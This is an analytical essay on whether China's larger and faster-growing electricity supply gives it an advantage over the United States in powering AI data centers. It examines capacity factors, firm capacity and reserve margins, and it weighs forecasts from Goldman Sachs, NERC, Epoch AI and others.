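# China's and the United States' capacity to build electricity for AI

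## How electricity limits AI computing, and the claim that China has the advantage

Current AI systems run on specialised chips, mostly graphics processing units (GPUs), which companies install by the hundred thousand in data centers. The chips use electricity both to train models, by adjusting a model's internal numbers over enormous quantities of data, and to run the finished models for users, which is called inference. Since about 2024, a number of executives, investors and analysts have argued that electricity, more than chips, will determine how fast a country can expand its AI computing. China generates more than twice as much electricity as the United States and adds power plants several times faster, so many of them conclude that China has the advantage.

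The argument is usually shortened to "China has more power," which conflates several quantities. A country can lead in one and trail in another.

### Capacity, generation and the hour of greatest need

The capacity of a power plant is the most power it can deliver at one moment. The unit for large plants is the gigawatt (GW), a billion watts, which is about the output of one large nuclear reactor. Generation is the electricity a plant produces over a period. The unit for whole countries is the terawatt-hour (TWh), equal to 1,000 GW for one hour. A 1 GW plant running at full capacity for all 8,760 hours of a year would generate 8.76 TWh.

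No plant runs at full output all year. A plant's capacity factor is its average output divided by its capacity, and this varies widely between technologies. According to the National Bureau of Statistics of China's *Statistical Communiqué of the People's Republic of China* (2026), China's nuclear plants generated 485 TWh in 2025 from 62 GW of capacity, while its solar panels generated 1,173 TWh from 1,202 GW. Those figures give capacity factors of about 89% for nuclear and 11% for solar, or nearer 13% for solar after allowing for panels that came online partway through the year. So a gigawatt of nuclear capacity yields seven or eight times as much electricity as a gigawatt of solar. Chinese statistics usually express capacity factor as utilisation hours, the number of hours at full output that would yield the actual generation. China's nuclear plants had roughly 7,800 utilisation hours in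 2025.

Annual totals still don't show whether supply can match demand at every moment, which is the hardest part of running a grid. A grid's peak load is the highest demand it meets in a year, and a plant's firm capacity is the part of its capacity that planners count on at that hour. An imaginary grid has 60 GW of gas plants and 40 GW of solar panels, and its demand peaks at 50 GW on a winter evening. Planners might count on 90% of the gas capacity, since a few plants will always be out of order, and on none of the solar, since the sun has set. Of the grid's 100 GW of capacity, 54 GW is then firm, which is 4 GW more than peak load. The reserve margin, which is that surplus as a percentage of peak load, is 8%.

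A data center draws power at a fairly even rate day and night, so a 1 GW site adds about 1 GW to peak load unless its owner agrees to cut back during the peak.

The U.S. Energy Information Administration's *Electricity generation, capacity, and sales in the United States* gives U.S. generation in 2025 as 4,429 TWh from larger plants and an estimated 93 TWh from small solar systems, mostly on rooftops. The table includes both.

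| 2025 | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Generation | 10,575 TWh | 4,522 TWh |
| Capacity at year's end | 3,891 GW | 1,340 GW |
| Average output over the year | 1,207 GW | 516 GW |
| Average output as a share of year-end capacity | 31% | 39% |

China leads the United States by 2.9 to 1 in capacity and 2.3 to 1 in generation. The ratios differ partly because of solar, which generates less per gigawatt than most other sources, and partly because China's capacity grew by 16% during the year and the newest plants had little time to run. China's capacity has since passed 4,000 GW, according to Xinhua's *China's installed power generation capacity exceeds 4 billion kilowatts* (2026). Neither ratio measures how much room a grid has for new customers, which depends on how much more its plants could generate. In both countries, existing factories and households already use nearly all the electricity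 that is generated.

### From the power plant to the chip

A transformer at the power plant raises the voltage of the electricity so that less energy is lost as heat in the wires. Power is voltage times current, so doubling the voltage halves the current needed to carry the same power. The heat a wire gives off grows with the square of the current, so halving the current cuts the loss to a quarter. Transmission lines carry the power to a substation near the customer, where other transformers lower the voltage. If any part of this path is missing, the customer gets no electricity, however many power plants the country has. Rogelberg (2026) reported in *Elon Musk warns the U.S. could soon be producing more chips* that two large data centers in Santa Clara, California, Nvidia's home town, may stand empty for years while they wait for electricity.

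Inside the site, equipment lowers the voltage further and converts the grid's alternating current into the direct current that electronics need. Much of the power never reaches the AI chips, or GPUs. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the inputs to AI, estimated the split for a site running Nvidia's GB200 servers at full load. For every watt the GPUs draw, the server draws 1.53 watts in total, because ordinary processors, storage and internal links also need power. Network switches and management machines outside the servers multiply that by 1.14, and cooling, lighting and electrical losses multiply it again by 1.4. The site therefore draws 2.44 watts for each watt the GPUs use, so the GPUs get about 40% of its power.

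That gives a simple formula:

> usable chips = the smaller of (chips owned) and (power available ÷ power per chip, overhead included)

Analysts often measure computing power in "H100-equivalents", after Nvidia's 2022 H100 chip, which has a rated power of 700 watts. With Epoch AI's overhead, each H100 needs about 1,700 watts, so a 1 GW site can run about 585,000 of them. This estimate is rough because Epoch AI took its overhead from newer servers. The research firm SemiAnalysis put the total at about 1,400 watts per H100, which would allow the same site to run about 714,000.

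If the site's owner has 400,000 chips, all of them run and about a third of the power goes unused. Another power plant would add no computing, because chips are the binding constraint, the input whose shortage limits how much computing the site can do. An owner with 900,000 chips would have to leave about 300,000 switched off, and buying more would not help because power is now the binding constraint.

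The amount of computing 1 GW can support depends on the efficiency of the chips, which matters a good deal for China. According to Epoch AI's *AI energy use*, the energy efficiency of AI hardware has improved by roughly 40% a year. A chip that does the same work for half the power doubles the computing 1 GW can support. A country limited to less efficient chips needs more gigawatts for the same computing. Plentiful power can compensate for that inefficiency, but only if the country has enough of the weaker chips.

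### How much power AI takes

Epoch AI estimates that all the AI chips the major manufacturers had sold by the end of 2025 would need about 30 GW to run. It multiplied the number of chips of each type by their rated power, and then by 2.5 for overhead. The estimate is an upper limit because it counts every chip sold, installed or not, and assumes that each runs at full power. It therefore doesn't show whether chips are sitting idle for lack of power.

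In *What you need to know about AI energy use*, written for Epoch AI, Ostrovsky (2026) reports that the worldwide figure was still in the "tens of gigawatts" by mid-2026, with a large share in the United States, and that data centers' power needs have roughly doubled every year. If that pace held from the 30 GW starting point, the total would be near 60 GW by the end of 2026, though this is an extrapolation.

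Thirty gigawatts running constantly for a year comes to 263 TWh, about 6% of American generation in 2025 and 2.5% of Chinese generation. AI does not yet use a large share of either country's electricity, so the worry is about growth. Ostrovsky calculates that American AI data centers could need 100 GW by 2030 if the trend continues, not far below the 120 GW that all of American industry consumed on average in 2025. Running constantly, they would use about a fifth of the electricity the country generates today. BloombergNEF, an energy research firm, expects far less. It projects that data centers of every kind will account for almost 7% of American demand and 2% of Chinese demand in 2030, as Bloomberg reported in Energy Connects' *China Ramps Up Energy Boom Flagged by Musk* (2026). Much of the disagreement about how serious the problem is depends on which of these two forecasts people accept.

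Either would be a change for American utilities. The U.S. Energy Information Administration found that U.S. electricity generation rose by 2.8% in 2025 to a record, after staying roughly flat from the mid-2000s to the early 2020s.

### Where the claim came from

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, gave the argument much of its early currency in 2024 with a series of essays. In one of them, Situational Awareness' *Racing to the Trillion-Dollar Cluster*, he projected that the largest training site would need about 1 GW in 2026, 10 GW in 2028 and 100 GW in 2030, and he called power probably the biggest constraint on supply. He thought chips a smaller one, because AI took up less than a tenth of the most advanced production at TSMC, the Taiwanese manufacturer. (That reasoning holds for companies that can order freely from TSMC. US export controls largely stop Chinese AI companies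 from doing so.)

Aschenbrenner thought the United States could solve the problem with natural gas, and the rival hosts that worried him in this essay were Gulf states. He wrote that the shale fields around Pennsylvania alone produced enough gas to generate nearly 150 GW, and that 100 GW of gas plants would cost about $100 billion. He thought building enough turbines would be harder, but doable. He later ran a hedge fund that bet on the same thesis. Fortune (2026) reported that its largest holding was Bloom Energy, which makes fuel cells for on-site power. The financial firm Citadel later bought the fund after the fund's AI positions fell, according to a Financial Times report relayed in Hunterbrook's *Do Bloom’s Fuel Cells Work as Claimed?*

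The comparison with China reached a wide audience in August 2025, after Rui Ma, who runs the media company Tech Buzz China, toured Chinese AI hubs and wrote that people there treated energy as a "solved problem". Roytburg (2025), in *AI experts return from China stunned*, reported her remarks alongside those of David Fishman, an electricity specialist at the consultancy The Lantau Group. Ma said she is no energy expert, and her evidence is what people told her in meetings. Fishman was more specific, describing a grid with so much spare capacity that planners welcome data centers as a way to "soak up oversupply". He said idle coal plants could cover any shortfall while China builds cleaner ones.

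In September, OpenAI's *Electrons Are Destiny* (2025) supplied the slogan "Electron Gap." A month later, Lehane (2025), the company's chief global affairs officer, used the phrase in an appeal to the White House. He pointed out that China had added 429 GW of capacity in 2024 and the United States 51 GW, and he asked for a national target of 100 GW a year. These figures measure capacity, so they count a gigawatt of solar the same as a gigawatt of nuclear. OpenAI also wanted tax credits widened to cover AI servers and data centers, federal loans and grants for equipment makers, and faster permits. At the time, it was planning nearly 7 GW of its own sites under the name Stargate.

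Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, describes AI as a cake with five layers: energy, chips, infrastructure, models and applications. In December 2025 he said that China has twice as much energy as the United States. For electricity, the ratio is slightly higher. By June 2026 he was calling the United States "woefully behind in energy production" in an interview (Boak, 2026, *Jensen Huang on his relationship with Trump*). Huang has also used China's energy supply to argue against limits on chip exports. According to the blogger thezvi's summary, *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang*, he told Patel in April 2026 that China has fully powered data centers standing empty and can simply run more of its weaker chips. If so, withholding Nvidia's chips achieves little. Nvidia would profit both from more American power plants to run its chips and from fewer limits on selling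 them to China.

Elon Musk has made the boldest and most easily checked version of the claim. At Davos in January 2026, he predicted that companies would "very soon", perhaps within the year, make "more chips than we can turn on", with China as the exception. His company xAI builds data centers. Tesla, which he also runs, was planning a large expansion in solar manufacturing and, as Rogelberg noted, was in talks to buy $2.9 billion of Chinese equipment for it. *China's electricity advantage in the AI race* (Tian and Wen, 2026) cites a stronger prediction by Musk, that China will "far exceed the rest of the world" in computing power.

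People with less commercial interest in the claim have said similar things. Samantha Gross, who directs energy research at the Brookings Institution, told Bloomberg that what sets the pace for American AI developers is "not chip availability, it's availability of power". *The Rise of “Watt’s Law”*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS, also treats power as the binding constraint on AI progress. But both describe a shortage in the United States, which doesn't establish that China can turn its surplus power into computing.

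### The claim as a chain of steps

Spelled out, the argument that electricity gives China the advantage needs all of the following to be true.

1. Progress in AI depends on the amount of computing, and more computing takes more electricity even as chips become more efficient.
2. China's grid can carry large new loads at the hour of peak demand, and America's mostly can't. Fishman's reserve margin of 80 to 100%, against about 15% in American regions, is the best-known evidence, and its worth depends on whether it counts firm capacity or all capacity.
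3. China is adding power faster, and enough of the new supply is available around the clock.
4. That power reaches the places where companies build data centers, and a new site gets connected sooner in China than in the United States.
5. The United States can't catch up quickly, because turbines, transformers, solar panels and batteries are scarce or come from China.
6. China has enough chips to use its extra power, or can make up for weaker chips by running more of them.
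7. American companies own, or will soon own, more chips than they can power. Epoch AI's researchers disputed this in December 2025, in an article that asked whether "almost everyone" was wrong about America's power problem.

A power shortage would slow American AI regardless of what happened in China, but China would also need enough chips to pull ahead. If Chinese companies can already power every chip they own, another hundred gigawatts would add no computing. The balance could shift again in a takeoff, a period in which AI speeds up its own improvement, because demand for chips and power would jump together and whichever supply was slower to expand would limit computing.

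## Spare capacity in each grid

Fishman gave Roytburg reserve margins of at least 80 to 100% for China and about 15% for American regions, but the two figures use different measures. The Chinese figure implies that the country has about twice the capacity it needs, which is true only if all capacity is counted, including solar panels that generate nothing at night. American regions count only firm capacity.

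The American margin is much higher than 15% if all capacity is counted. The United States had 1,340 GW of capacity at the end of 2025, and its demand that summer peaked at about 759 GW, according to the U.S. Energy Information Administration, so its margin was 77%. China's peak that year was about 1,507 GW, based on figures in Mysteel's *NDRC* (2026), so its margin was 158%, about twice America's rather than six times. Firm capacity matters more to a data center that runs through the evening, and by that measure China's lead is much smaller and may not exist.

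### How much of each plant counts

The hard part of calculating a reserve margin is deciding how much of each plant's capacity to count as firm. PJM, the largest American grid operator, uses a measure called effective load-carrying capability. Its planners simulate the grid hour by hour over many years of weather and random breakdowns, and count the shortages. Then they add, say, 1,000 megawatts (MW) of solar panels to the simulation and work out how much perfectly reliable capacity would have reduced the shortages by the same amount. If the answer is 130 MW, solar gets a credit of 13%.

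CSIS's *The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance* lists PJM's credits as 95% for nuclear, 84% for coal, 78% for gas, 34% for onshore wind and 13% for solar. Gas ranks below coal because winter storms can interrupt its fuel supply. Solar's credit is low because many of the riskiest hours fall on dark winter mornings and evenings. It would be higher on a grid that runs short on summer afternoons, but once panels cover the afternoon shortfall, the tightest hour moves to after sunset and further panels add little.

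Coal and gas plants also get less credit because of breakdowns, which have become more common. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which monitors the continent's grids, found that the energy lost to plants being unavailable rose in 2025 by 39.8 TWh for coal and 19.1 TWh for gas (DiGangi, 2026, *Deployable reserves shrinking as coal, gas forced outage rates rise*).

CSIS applied PJM's credits to all American power plants. It found that total capacity had grown by 172 GW since 2010, but effective capacity had stagnated and may have fallen, because wind and solar had replaced coal plants with much higher credits. CSIS concluded that the country has effectively no spare capacity, so each new gigawatt of data centers needs a new gigawatt of firm capacity in the same planning region. CSIS acknowledges that this adjustment is rough because other grid operators use different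 credits.

### China's margin, calculated twice

China had 4,130 GW of capacity at the end of September 2026, including 2,590 GW from non-fossil sources, according to China Electricity Council figures reported by 林 (2026) in *前三季度全国电力消费单出炉*. Its record peak load, set that summer, was 1,557 GW. Counting all of this capacity, the same calculation gives a margin of 165% over peak load.

The table below applies two sets of credits. The first uses PJM's. The second assumes that the peak comes on a still summer evening, so it credits solar at zero and wind at 10%. The 10% for wind and the 60% for hydropower are not official figures. Changing the hydropower credit by ten percentage points changes the margin by about three. The wind, nuclear and hydropower capacities are approximate.

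| Source | Capacity | Firm capacity, PJM's credits | Firm capacity, still evening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coal, gas and oil | 1,540 GW | 1,294 GW (84%) | 1,294 GW (84%) |
| Nuclear | 60 GW | 57 GW (95%) | 57 GW (95%) |
| Hydropower and other | 520 GW | 312 GW (60%) | 312 GW (60%) |
| Wind | 700 GW | 238 GW (34%) | 70 GW (10%) |
| Solar | 1,310 GW | 170 GW (13%) | 0 GW (0%) |
| Total | 4,130 GW | 2,071 GW | 1,733 GW |
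| Margin over peak load | 165% | 33% | 11% |

So the margin falls from 165% to somewhere between 11% and 33%, depending mostly on what wind and solar contribute at the critical hour. Two adjustments would raise it:

- **Batteries.** The table leaves them out. China had 167 GW of them in September, able to run for 2.61 hours on average, according to the country's National Energy Administration (国家能源局 (2026)). Spread over a four-hour peak, they could supply about 109 GW, or 7 points of margin, if operators saved all of them for it.
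- **Breakdowns.** Many American grids count coal, gas and nuclear plants at full output and rely on the margin to cover outages. Counting China's plants that way raises the still-evening margin from 11% to 27%, which is the fairer figure to set beside an American target of 15%.

The Chinese government's own figure is closer to the bottom of the range. China's power-system plan for 2026 to 2030, *新型电力系统建设“十五五”规划* (2026), puts the national "supply adequacy" ratio below 1.1 in 2025 and requires it to exceed 1.1 by 2030. The plan doesn't define the ratio. If it means available capacity divided by peak load, the official margin in 2025 was under 10%. The ratio is the only binding indicator of the 16 in the plan's main table, which suggests the government doesn't think it has twice the capacity it needs.

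A grid has to keep some capacity in reserve. If China reserved capacity equal to a tenth of its peak load, it would have about 20 GW left for data centers and other new round-the-clock customers on the still-evening estimate, or about 360 GW with PJM's credits. All the AI chips sold worldwide by the end of 2025 would need about 30 GW. With only 20 GW to spare, firm capacity would become a real limit on Chinese AI within a few years unless China kept building, whereas with 360 GW it wouldn't matter for a long time.

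The national total also doesn't show local differences, and a surplus in one province can't always cover a shortage in another. The plan puts the provinces' capacity to support one another at 80 GW in 2025, about 5% of peak load, with a target of 120 GW by 2030.

### How the grid coped in 2026, and why it failed in 2021 and 2022

China's grid got through the summer of 2026 without a general shortage. National load set four records, and the National Energy Administration said supply was sufficient everywhere. But the summer was an easier test than planners had expected, because load peaked some 40 GW below the government's May forecast of around 1,600 GW, which Lin (2026) reported in *China Says Summer Power Load May Hit All-Time High Amid Hot Weather*. Much of eastern and central China was cooler than the year before, and household electricity use in Anhui province fell by 16.5% in the third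 quarter.

Customers also helped when load reached 1,551 GW on 14 July. Office buildings set their air-conditioning one degree higher, car chargers slowed down, and data centers postponed non-urgent computing, according to *高温大考下的城市“隐形电厂”* (康, 2026). According to the five-year plan, customers can cut just over 3% of peak load, or roughly 47 GW at the 2026 peak. The plan aims for more than 5% by 2030.

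The China Electricity Council expects supply and demand to balance overall in the coming winter, but warns that a widespread cold wave or a fuel shortage could leave supply tight in some areas at peak hours.

China has recently had electricity shortages despite its spare capacity. In January 2021 it had about 2,200 GW of capacity and a record peak of about 1,190 GW, a margin of 85% by Fishman's method. Around 20 provinces still rationed electricity that autumn. Coal prices had soared while the government limited what power plants could charge, so many plants lost money on each unit they sold and cut their output. Some provinces also restricted factories to meet energy-saving targets. In 2022, drought and extreme heat caused a shortage in Sichuan, which gets about four-fifths of its electricity from hydropower, and the province shut factories for days to keep homes supplied.

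In both cases the plants existed but lacked coal or water, so a margin of 80 to 100%, counting all capacity, did not prevent shortages. China has since let coal-power prices move more freely and quickly built many more plants, which makes a repeat of 2021 less likely.

### Idle plants and falling utilisation hours

Chinese power plants run well below capacity, which is another sign of slack. They averaged 2,406 utilisation hours in the first ten months of 2026, 214 fewer than a year earlier, according to 每日经济新闻's *国家能源局：截至10月底全国累计发电装机容量41.6亿千瓦，同比增长10.9%* (2026). The period had 7,296 hours, so the average plant ran at 33% of its capacity.

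The other 67% cannot all be counted as spare. Solar has a low capacity factor, so its growing share of the fleet pulls the average down even if no plant runs less. But this explains only part of the decline. Total capacity grew by 10.9% in the year to October, while electricity use grew by 3.9% in the first three quarters, so some plants had to run less.

Coal plants accounted for much of the cut. Their output fell from a year earlier by 4.0% in July, 4.6% in August and 1.9% in September, even as the country set load records. Coal still supplied 49.1% of China's electricity, from a fleet of somewhat under 1,310 GW. (Solar overtook coal in July as the largest source by capacity.) If coal keeps that share of the roughly 10,800 TWh the China Electricity Council expects the country to use in 2026, coal plants will run at about 47% of capacity on average.

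At 75%, the same plants would generate about 3,200 TWh more a year, roughly twelve times what all the AI chips sold by the end of 2025 would use if they ran constantly. This is probably the best argument that China has abundant electricity, and it fits Fishman's remark about idle coal plants. China could generate far more energy over the year than it does now, but it has much less spare firm capacity at peak demand. Burning the extra coal would also conflict with the government's climate targets.

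The Chinese government seems to see data centers partly as a way to use surplus electricity. In *Are Data Centers the Solution to China’s Renewables Excess Capacity?*, Ma (2026) interprets the country's latest energy plan as an attempt to use data centers to absorb unused wind and solar power, much of which is in western China.

### Goldman Sachs's forecast of 400 GW

The most quoted forecast of China's spare capacity comes from a November 2025 research note by the bank Goldman Sachs. Unlike Fishman's figure, it discounts plants that may be unavailable at the peak. Goldman expects China to have about 400 GW of effective spare capacity by 2030, more than three times the roughly 120 GW it expects all the world's data centers to need. According to Wallstreetcn's *Electricity changes the AI competition landscape!* (2025), Goldman bases this on China continuing to build renewable, coal, gas and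 nuclear plants.

Goldman also puts the 400 GW at 25% of peak demand, which implies a peak of about 1,600 GW in 2030. China's peak had already reached 1,557 GW in the summer of 2026, up 50 GW from a year earlier, even though the summer was fairly mild. If it keeps rising by 50 GW a year, it will pass 1,750 GW by 2030. Goldman's figures imply about 2,000 GW of firm capacity, which would then leave a margin of about 240 GW, or 14%. Goldman may have defined the peak differently, but its forecast of spare capacity looks too high unless China adds more firm capacity than the bank assumed.

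China may well do so. The government's plan calls for nuclear capacity to rise from 62 GW to about 110 GW by 2030, and for 80 GW of new grid batteries designed to supply the peak for four hours. The added nuclear capacity and the batteries would together cover nearly two-thirds of a 200 GW rise in peak load. Coal, hydropower and customers who cut their use would have to cover the rest just to keep the surplus from shrinking.

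Goldman found that the effective margin in the United States had fallen from 26% to 19% in five years, and that it could drop below the usual minimum of 15% by 2030 if data centers grow fast. Eight of the 13 regional grids were already at or below the critical level (Murtaugh, *Goldman Sees China Power Push Giving It Edge Over US*, 2025). In January 2026, Samantha Dart, who helps lead the bank's commodities research, said that almost all American grids would lack critical spare capacity by 2030 (Bloomberg, *Goldman Sachs Warns US Grids Face Power Crunch by 2030*, 2026).

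In its forecast for the United States, Goldman assumed that new plants wouldn't make up for planned coal closures and that there would still be too few batteries to fill the gap. Both assumptions are now weaker, because utilities have postponed many of the closures, as CSIS noted, and developers have been adding batteries quickly.

### The American margins, region by region

A national reserve margin is even less informative for the United States than for China, because separate operators run the US regional grids and the lines between them often have limited capacity. NERC therefore assesses each area separately. It rates an area as high risk if its reserve margin will fall below the regulator's target, or if expected shortages exceed a limit of roughly one day in ten years.

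By that standard, 13 of the 23 areas NERC covers in the United States and Canada face elevated or high risk within five years, according to POWER Magazine. The high-risk areas include:

- PJM, which serves the largest cluster of data centers in the world, in Northern Virginia
- MISO, which runs from Minnesota to Louisiana
- most of Texas
- the Northwest and the Great Basin
- the central part of the Southeast

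In its January 2026 long-term assessment, NERC expects summer peak load to rise by 224 GW over ten years, to 24% above the 2025 peak, with new data centers accounting for most of the increase, as Utility Dive reported. It expects winter peak load to rise by 246 GW.

The near-term outlook is better. NERC found that for the summer of 2026, every area had enough capacity for normal conditions, and only New England, the Northwest and the Canadian province of Saskatchewan faced an elevated risk of shortfalls in extreme conditions. One reason was that developers had added more than 58 GW since the previous summer, including 16.4 GW of solar, 14.7 GW of batteries and 6.7 GW of gas, according to Energy Central's *EXECUTIVE SUMMARY — NERC 2026 SUMMER RELIABILITY ASSESSMENT* (2026). Analysts quoted in Larson's *Why a Calmer Summer Outlook Hasn’t Settled the Capacity Question* (2026) said this brought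 temporary relief but did not solve the problem.

The winter outlook is similar. NERC considers the system better prepared than a year ago, but parts of the Midwest, the Southeast and New England could run short if pipelines or power lines are constrained in extreme weather (Walton, 2026, *Fuel constraints could challenge grid this winter, despite resource improvements*). The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, which regulates interstate power markets, also found more generation than last winter but warned that data center demand had reduced the margin for error (The Times Leader, 2026, *Federal regulator warns electric grid at risk in winter cold*).

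NERC may be too pessimistic about the longer term. The consultancy Grid Strategies (2026) found that new plants had exceeded NERC's expectations year after year. Its *A Preliminary Review of Seasonal Capacity Supply* notes that NERC's long-term assessment appears to assume less new generation than other forecasts do. A watchdog has good reason to count only plants that are nearly certain, but a forecast that leaves out likely plants while including many likely data centers will tend to predict shortages that don't happen.

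**PJM** has the clearest shortage on paper. It holds auctions to pay power plants for capacity, which is a promise to be available at peak demand. For 2025, capacity cost PJM's electricity suppliers $14.7 billion, up from $2.2 billion the year before, according to Works in Progress' *What's really slowing down the AI buildout*. In December 2025, PJM's auction for the year starting in June 2027 fell 6.6 GW short of its requirement, even at the highest price its rules allowed. That left a reserve margin of 14.8% against a target of 20%.

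A margin below target means the risk of blackouts in 2027 is higher than PJM considers acceptable, but they aren't certain, and the operator can still buy more capacity or ask customers to cut back. In July 2026 the region's load reached a record of about 168 GW, and wholesale prices for the following day's peak hours rose to $479 per megawatt-hour at PJM's main trading hub, Micek (2026) reported. PJM (2026) expects 182 GW of capacity this winter for a peak of about 147.5 GW, but says demand is growing faster than supply.

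Spare capacity in **Texas** is harder to judge. Its main grid operator, ERCOT, has forecast that it won't have enough power to meet demand by the summer of 2028, according to Works in Progress. Yet the grid had little trouble on 22 July 2026, when load reached a record 91.1 GW, 6% above the previous record from 2023 (EIA, *Hourly peak load in ERCOT set a new record*, 2026). In *By the Numbers* (2026), Wamsted and Feaster found that prices stayed low and stable all summer, whereas in 2023 they had spiked repeatedly. They credit the state's large additions of solar panels and batteries. The 2028 forecast depends heavily on how many of the data centers with pending requests for power actually open.

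Texas also shows that a high margin doesn't guarantee enough power. NERC projected a 36% margin there for the winter of 2025–26, but the grid operator still estimated a 1.8% chance of having to cut off customers on the January day with the highest forecast demand, S&P Global reported. A severe freeze can raise demand and stop gas plants at the same time.

### The room outside peak hours

Operators build grids to meet peak demand, so even a grid that is short of power at those times has plants standing idle most of the time. In 2024, 42% of capacity on ERCOT, the main Texas grid, went unused for half of all hours, according to Works in Progress. Even in the very hot record week of August 2026, its load averaged 74.5 GW, according to EIA's *Weekly average load in ERCOT continues near record high* (2026), nearly 17 GW below July's peak.

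Average load in the United States was about 68% of its peak in 2025, while China's will be about 79% in 2026. American demand varies more, so the American grid has more spare capacity outside the peak, relative to its size. A data center could use that capacity if it were a flexible load, one that cuts its draw when the grid is short of power.

In *Rethinking Load Growth*, Norris, Profeta and colleagues (2025) at Duke University estimated how much flexible new load the United States could take. They collected nine years of hourly demand from 22 grid areas that together serve about 95% of American peak load. They treated each area's highest past summer and winter peaks as a ceiling that its power plants could already meet. They then added a constant new load and assumed it would cut back whenever total demand would otherwise have exceeded the ceiling.

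Suppose a grid has a ceiling of 50 GW and gains 2 GW of data centers. The data centers can run at full power whenever other customers use less than 48 GW. When other customers use 49.5 GW, the data centers have to cut their use by 1.5 GW. The researchers kept increasing the new load until these cuts added up to a chosen share of the energy it would otherwise have used in a year.

The 22 areas could take 76 GW of new load if that load's energy use were cut by 0.25% over a year, or 126 GW if it were cut by 1%. A 0.25% reduction is equivalent to shutting down completely for 22 hours, but most of the cuts would be partial, so they would be spread over about 85 hours a year on average. A typical cut would last less than two hours. If the estimate is right, the United States could run more than twice as many AI chips as had been sold worldwide by the end of 2025 without new power plants for them.

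The usable amount is probably lower, for several reasons. The calculation compares total demand with a ceiling and leaves out the limits of power lines, which may prevent a data center in Northern Virginia from using spare capacity elsewhere in PJM. It also assumes that the plants that met past peaks are available all year, but operators take many of them offline for maintenance in spring and autumn, when demand is low. A large constant load would leave less time for that maintenance. Some of those plants have since closed, and increasing breakdowns at coal and gas plants further reduce what is left. Other new customers, such as factories, can also use the same spare capacity.

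Data center owners also have to agree to cut back at peak times. Chips cost far more than the electricity they use, so leaving them idle is expensive, and a company serving millions of users can't shut down on the hottest afternoon of the year. But it could move work to another region, postpone training, or run on batteries or backup generators for two hours. Losing a quarter of one percent of the year's energy is a small loss compared with waiting years for a full connection. It is harder to make the promise reliable enough for a grid operator to plan around, since one large site that fails to cut back at the peak could cause the shortage the arrangement was meant to avoid.

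## New power plants: how much each country adds in a year

China added 543 GW of power plants in 2025, about 12 times the roughly 44 GW that the United States added when both are counted the same way. The common claim that China builds ten times faster is based on a US total of about 53 GW, from EIA's *New U.S. electric generating capacity expected to reach a record high* (2026). That total covers only utility-scale projects, so it leaves out small solar systems, which added another 6.3 GW according to North American Clean Energy's *Renewables were 26% of U.S. electrical generation* (2026). It also includes 15 GW of batteries, which store electricity but don't generate any. The 44 GW figure adds the small solar systems and subtracts the batteries to match China's total, which includes rooftop solar and leaves out batteries.

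In the table below, the 2026 column covers January to September for China and the twelve months to September for the United States.

| Capacity added (GW) | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| China: solar and wind | 356 | 434 | 170 |
| China: other power plants | 73 | 109 | 80 |
| **China: total without batteries** | **429** | **543** | **250** |
| US: solar farms | 31 | 27 | 28 |
| US: batteries | about 10 | 15 | 18 |
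| US: wind, gas and other | about 10 | 11 | 16 |
| **US: total without rooftop solar** | **51** | **53** | **62** |

China's 2025 figure includes 315 GW of solar and 119 GW of wind, according to PVTIME's *315GW+119GW* (2026). The other 109 GW is everything else. Xinhua's *China's newly installed wind, solar power capacity up 22 pct in 2025* (2026) reported that wind and solar additions grew 22% in 2025, and the 2024 split is calculated from that growth rate. The latest American figures come from Voltgrid News' *EIA* (2026).

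### Converting capacity to average output and firm capacity

Chinese solar panels generated as much electricity in 2025 as they would in 1,088 hours at full power, according to *2026年电力行业分析* (2026) by the credit-rating agency 联合资信. Dividing by the 8,760 hours in a year gives a capacity factor of 12.4%, so 315 GW of new panels would generate 39 GW on average. The same calculation uses 1,979 hours for wind, 3,367 for hydropower and 4,147 for coal and gas.

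American solar and wind farms generate more electricity per gigawatt of capacity than Chinese ones, partly because many are in sunnier or windier places. Their capacity factors are roughly 24% for solar and 34% for wind. The figure is about 17% for rooftop panels and, according to the EIA, 58% for gas plants.

For firm capacity, the table uses the still-evening credits from the previous section, which count solar at zero and wind at 10%. American gas plants count at 78%, the credit PJM gives them. Batteries count in proportion to how much of a four-hour peak they can cover, which is 65% for Chinese batteries, which last about 2.6 hours, and 75% for American ones, assuming they last three hours.

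| 2025 additions (GW) | China: capacity | China: average output | China: firm | US: capacity | US: average output | US: firm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solar, with rooftops | 315 | 39 | 0 | 33.5 | 7.6 | 0 |
| Wind | 119 | 27 | 12 | 5.8 | 2.0 | 0.6 |
| Hydropower | 13 | 2 | 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Coal, gas and other | 96 | 45 | 81 | 5.0 | 2.9 | 3.9 |
| **All power plants** | **543** | **113** | **101** | **44.3** | **12.5** | **4.5** |
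| Batteries | 66 | 0 | 43 | 15 | 0 | 11.3 |
| **Plants and batteries** | **609** | **113** | **144** | **59.3** | **12.5** | **15.8** |

The entries for American wind and Chinese batteries are estimates. EIA reports only that the United States added less than half as much wind capacity as the 11.8 GW planned for 2026. China's battery additions are calculated from its total battery capacity, which grew 85% to 144.7 GW according to Mercom India's *China Installed 1.2 TW of Solar, 650 GW of Wind Capacity* (2026). More than half of China's new hydropower was pumped storage, which works like a battery, so only the rest counts towards average output.

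China added 12 times as much capacity as the United States, but only about 9 times as much average output. Its lead in firm capacity is also about 9 to 1 with batteries, or 10 to 1 with PJM's more generous credits for wind and solar. Solar inflates the Chinese capacity total, as 543 GW of new capacity yields only 113 GW of average output. The American total shrinks nearly as much because American developers also built mostly solar and batteries.

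Excluding batteries, China added about 96 GW of firm capacity from coal, gas and other plants, and the United States added about 5 GW, a ratio of 22 to 1. Plant closures offset part of the American gain. Voltgrid News reported that US gas capacity grew by 5.8 GW in the year to September 2026, while coal capacity fell by 2.7 GW.

The China Electricity Council does a similar conversion. In February 2026 it expected China to add over 400 GW of capacity during the year, but only about 100 GW of "effective" capability (廖 2026, *中电联发布2026年电力供需预测报告*).

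### What is left for AI after other demand grows

New plants help AI only if other customers don't need the electricity first. China used 10,368 TWh in 2025, 5% more than the year before, according to S&P Global's *China's 2025 power consumption tops 10 trillion kWh for first time* (2026). The increase of about 494 TWh equals the output of 56 GW of plants running at full power all year. American generation rose by 2.8%, or about 14 GW by the same measure.

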